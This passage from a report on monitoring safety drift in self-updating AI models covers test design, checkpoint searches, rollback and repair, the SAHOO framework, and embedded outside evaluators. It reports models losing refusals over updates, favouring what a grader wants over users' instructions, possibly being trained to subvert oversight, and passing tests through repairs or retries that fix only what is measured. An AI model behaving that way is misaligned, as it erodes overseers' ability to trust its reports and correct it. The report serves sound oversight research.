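standard errors. A developer that checks 30 updates and stops at the first failure can end with at most 31 versions, so the limit is 2.6 standard errors. Choosing the best of five candidates in each of 30 rounds creates 5³⁰ possible paths and raises the limit to 9.8. Statisticians use the same principle to design reusable holdouts, which are test sets that stay valid through many uses because each answer reveals very little.

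A sealed set takes a lot of work to maintain because every repair requires new prompts. Once the developer uses the set's failures to repair the model, the set becomes an ordinary open test. SALAD-Bench's 42 batches of 500 requests would last about ten months if the developer opened one each week. But those requests are public and may already be in the training data, so people would have to write and check private replacements.

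Opening the sealed set rarely also delays detection. At one update every five hours, about 34 updates would pass between weekly tests, and the model in the example would lose ten points. The developer still needs the open test for frequent testing, and can use the sealed one to check whether the open test still works.

A test written after training has some of the same value, since it can't have influenced that training. OpenAI's revised system card identifies which alignment tests the company built after training. But training continues in a self-update loop, so a new test stays independent only until its results start to influence the next update. Even a perfect result applies only to the version tested. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) that no test of a model's replies alone can guarantee that the model will stay safe after its next update.

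## What would a monitoring plan look like, and what do developers do now?

A practical monitoring plan runs a small test after every update and a broader one at intervals, sets a limit on cumulative drift, and uses a sealed test set to check that the other tests still work. Leading developers now test some intermediate checkpoints and show some of them to outside evaluators. None appears to have published a cumulative drift limit or a record of cumulative drift.

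### A plan for 100 updates

Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 model replies to monitor 100 updates, which would take about three weeks at Composer's pace. It could spend them like this:

| Use | Replies |
|---|---|
| The original answers the small test's 500 requests 16 times | 8,000 |
| Small test after each of 100 updates | 50,000 |
| Large test of the original and of every 20th version (6 × 3,190) | 19,140 |
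| Sealed test of the original and of versions 50 and 100 (3 × 1,000) | 3,000 |
| Reserve for investigating alarms | 19,860 |

The small test covers only harmful requests in chat, and its scores go into a CUSUM with the settings described earlier. If the model never changes, the chance of a false alarm over 100 updates is about 10%.

The large test looks for losses that the small one can't show. Its 3,190 replies consist of:

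- 1,000 to other harmful requests in chat
- 500 to harmful requests that come with tools
- 250 to harmless requests that look harmful
- 1,440 to value probes on self-interest and oversight, with reasoning on and off

Total drift is limited to a five-point drop from the original model's score on the 1,000 harmful requests. Under the acceptance rule described earlier, a version passes only if its measured loss is under about 2.9 points. The value probes are too imprecise to enforce a five-point limit, so a drop on them should lead to a second test with more questions.

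The developer opens the sealed set only twice. If the loss on the sealed set is more than about three points larger than on the small test, the small test has probably stopped representing other harmful requests. The developer also has to save every checkpoint, the data that produced it and every reply, because an investigation needs all three.

### Many small tests or a few large ones?

Instead of running the small test, a developer could use the same 50,000 replies to test 5,000 requests at every tenth update, or 25,000 at every fiftieth. The table compares these choices for a model that starts at 95% and, from a random time onward, loses 0.3 points per update. Each choice gives one false alarm per 931 updates on average. The calculation assumes that the baseline is known exactly and that 500 requests give a standard error of one point. The small tests use the CUSUM, and the larger ones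 use a single threshold.

| Test | Average loss before an alarm | Loss exceeded in about 1 case in 20 | Average updates to catch a sudden ten-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 requests, every update | 2.1 points | 3 points | 1 |
| 5,000 requests, every 10 updates | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 requests, every 20 updates | 3.5 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 25,000 requests, every 50 updates | 7.7 | 14 | 25.5 |

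For a slow decline, testing 500 requests after every update is almost as good as testing 5,000 after every tenth, and vice versa. Ten small tests provide as much information as one test ten times the size, and the running total combines their results. With longer gaps, the large tests do worse because they are far more precise than necessary and the model keeps declining between them.

Frequent small tests are better than infrequent large ones at catching a sudden drop, and they can work with a less precise baseline. With 8,000 replies from the original model, the baseline's standard error is about 0.25 points. This is a quarter of the standard error of a 500-request test, but four-fifths of the standard error of a 5,000-request test.

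The table leaves out one advantage of large tests. A set of 5,000 requests represents the full range of harmful requests better than a set of 500, and a few changed answers that carry over from version to version affect its results less. The plan therefore includes both large and small tests.

### What to do after an alarm

The developer should pause the loop and repeat the measurement with harmful requests that no earlier test has used. The original and current versions should answer these requests on the same server, and the same judge should score both sets of replies. If each version answers 2,000 requests, for 4,000 replies in total, the test would confirm a real loss of 2.1 points about 80% of the time.

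The next step is to find where the loss began. If one update caused it, the developer can find that update with a binary search of the saved checkpoints. Suppose the large test shows that the model, when it has tools, refused 95% of harmful requests at update 40 but only 85% at update 60. The developer tests checkpoint 50. If the rate is near 95%, the cause lies in updates 51 to 60, and if it is near 85%, the cause lies in updates 41 to 50. Repeatedly halving the range finds the update in at most five tests. With 500 requests per test, that takes at most 2,500 replies, compared with 9,500 for testing all 19 checkpoints in between. A search through all 100 updates takes at most seven tests.

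If one test gives the wrong result, the rest of the search looks in the wrong place. With 500 requests per test, this is unlikely for a ten-point drop. For a three-point drop, each test of that size would be wrong about 8% of the time, and roughly one search in three would identify the wrong update. Using 2,000 requests per test reduces the error rate for the whole search to about one in 50. This uses 10,000 replies, which the reserve can cover.

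### When no single update is to blame

Halving assumes that the loss is either fully present or absent at each checkpoint. If the model instead lost half a point at each of the 20 updates, checkpoint 50 would refuse about 90% of the requests, halfway between the two ends. A search that only checks whether the rate is below 90% would settle on an update near the middle. Undoing that update would recover only half a point of the ten lost.

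The developer can avoid this by comparing the middle checkpoint with both ends. With 500 requests, a rate of 90% is 3 standard errors from 95% and 2.4 from 85%, so the first test of the search suggests a gradual loss. Two sudden five-point drops could give the same result, but testing checkpoints 45 and 55 would help distinguish the two patterns.

An update can also be harmful only in combination with earlier updates. In the self-distillation experiments, compliance rose only when each round started from the already altered model. Training the original model on one round's data could therefore fail to reveal a harmful update.

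Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a related distinction between local causes, such as a bad dataset or a broken reward model, and diffuse ones, such as a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks. For a pilot study, it proposes choosing two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and examining only the training data between them. This works well for a local cause, but a steady decline has no such pair of checkpoints. Apollo Research also worries that a developer's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that a failure was easy to diagnose and fix, which is a good reason to be suspicious of a neat answer from a halving search.

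When the loss of safety is diffuse, it is better to experiment with the training loop. The developer can restart several short runs from the same checkpoint, each with a different reward, filter or source of tasks, and see which change slows the decline.

### Rolling back or repairing

Once a loss is confirmed, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or train the current one to behave safely again. Before choosing, it can put the last version within the drift limit back into service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

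Rolling back is the better choice when the search finds one faulty update. The developer fixes the cause, restarts from the checkpoint before that update and loses only the skills gained since. Rolling back helps less after a gradual decline, because an earlier checkpoint is only somewhat safer, and the decline will start again if the loop stays the same. In the example above, going back 20 updates would recover the ten points, but at Composer's pace they would be lost again in 100 hours.

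Repairing a model keeps its newer skills but may fix only the behavior the test measures, as happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on test-like scenarios. Apollo Research points out that each repair can be reasonable by itself, but repeatedly noticing bad signs and training them away amounts to optimizing against those signs. It recommends that developers record each intervention and what prompted it, and share the record with outside reviewers.

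Rolling back can go wrong in the same way. A forum post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, describes a "naive method" for dangerous capabilities, in which a developer restarts from the last checkpoint with a different mix of data until the model no longer triggers the test. Each retry gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so whichever method developers choose, they should judge the result with requests that were not used in the repair or the retries.

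### SAHOO, a published framework

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete published proposal for monitoring repeated self-improvement. It tests the proposal with Qwen3-8B on 63 coding tasks, 63 school math problems and 63 questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. In each cycle, the model answers a task, the system scores the answer, and the scores go into a prompt that asks for an improvement. The paper calls the result an improved model, but the procedure it describes revises answers without retraining the weights, so these cycles don't seem to be updates the model applies to itself.

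SAHOO's main measure is the Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four differences between the current output and the original model's:

GDI = 0.38 Δ_semantic + 0.29 Δ_distributional + 0.21 Δ_structural + 0.12 Δ_lexical.

The semantic part turns each of two answers into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures the angle between the lists. The distributional part compares a collection of recent answers with the baseline in the same numerical space. The structural part counts changes in features such as length, line count and use of code blocks, and the lexical part compares how often each word appears. A score of 0.44 or more counts as critical drift.

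Sahoo and colleagues are right to compare each new version of the model with the original instead of the previous version. Their framework also stops a run when quality seems likely to decline or when the answers violate all their constraints, such as a ban on made-up facts. They recommend saving a checkpoint at every cycle and having people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles.

The four weights and the alarm threshold were calibrated on 54 observations, three cycles from each of 18 tasks, which people labeled for substantial drift. Another passage gives six tasks in total. Observations from the same task are related, so this is very little data for setting five values.

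In the main experiment, quality rose by 18.3% on code, 16.8% on math and 3.8% on truthfulness. The average index was 0.320, 0.330 and 0.354 respectively, all below the threshold, partly because a run stops when its index crosses the threshold. The experiment had no comparison group without the safeguards, so we can't tell from the results whether SAHOO prevented any drift.

### Does the Goal Drift Index measure safety?

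The index measures how much the output has changed, and says little about whether it has become less safe. A model that starts refusing in one line instead of three paragraphs would raise the structural and lexical parts while being just as safe. Correcting a wrong answer also raises the index. Conversely, the semantic part can add at most 0.38, so even a complete reversal of meaning would not reach 0.44 unless another part moved too. (The distributional part probably would, since it uses the same representation of meaning.)

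The paper's results support this doubt. The coding and math answers violated no constraints, while the truthfulness answers had 170 violations, more than half of which involved making things up. Yet the average index was only 0.034 higher for truthfulness than for code, about 1.6 standard errors. None of the tasks tested refusals, shutdown or power-seeking.

The sample is also too small to detect slow regression. Sahoo and colleagues chose 63 tasks per domain to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power. By the usual formula, a paired comparison needs (2.8/0.3)² = 87 tasks to detect an effect of that size, and with 63 tasks it can detect about 0.35 standard deviations. At a refusal rate of 95%, 0.3 standard deviations is 6.5 percentage points, more than 20 times the 0.3 percentage points that the model in the running example loses per update.

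The paper gives contradictory figures for how many tasks converged, meaning that their quality almost stopped changing for three cycles. One passage gives 27.5% but also a count of 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. A later passage gives 91.5%, the main table gives 91.0%, and a figure caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge within 20 cycles. The paper also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, although converged tasks were supposed to stop after about nine. If 27.5% is right, most of the answers were still changing when the experiment ended, and the claim of long-run stability is much weaker.

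SAHOO is most useful as an outline of what to log and when to stop. Its index could help select replies for a judge to read, but it shouldn't replace a refusal rate.

### What developers' policies promise

Frontier developers' safety policies have long included tests during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that these policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. In its original framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes capability evaluations during development and before deployment. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI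 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These evaluations mostly test whether a model has become capable of something dangerous, but a model can stop refusing harmful requests without gaining any such capability. A schedule based on compute would also work poorly for self-applied updates, because each update may use so little compute that dozens could pass before the next doubling.

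OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) comes closer to what slow regression requires. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines are early, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

Some results for individual training snapshots are public. Apollo Research compared deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, with the same behaviors in recent OpenAI models and in pre-release checkpoints. Such a comparison can reveal a change late in training, but it covers only a few snapshots of one model and doesn't provide a continuous record.

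### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to have limited access and little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says testers received early checkpoints, and it reproduces contract terms that required OpenAI's written approval before publication. The terms treated unreleased snapshots and their outputs as confidential, so a tester who found a decline between two snapshots couldn't have reported it without OpenAI's permission.

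Both leading American developers changed their arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says the company has started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

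Such redactions have already affected METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the same happened to a study of drift, readers might learn that a model had become less safe without seeing the measurements over time.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involves four organizations. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can sample checkpoints from it, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and their work will include examining whether training encourages models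 to subvert oversight, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

The fourth, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the program much more restrictive than the company's chief executive had promised. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The limit on publishing matters for slow regression because most versions in a long series of updates may never reach the public.

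These arrangements let outsiders see drift between checkpoints, which they would miss by testing only the final model. Apollo Research's main argument for testing intermediate checkpoints is that a bad tendency can appear partway through training and then disappear from view. But OpenAI's pilots run for fixed periods, so a slow decline will show up only if someone repeats the same measurements from one period to the next.

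No leading developer appears to have published a limit on the total loss of safe behavior it would accept over a series of updates, or scores for one disposition at every checkpoint in such a series. A system card may contain a partial comparison that has attracted little notice. In the nearest published result, Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found that models can increasingly favor what they think a grader wants over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. That work followed a disposition through training, but not through updates that models applied to themselves.
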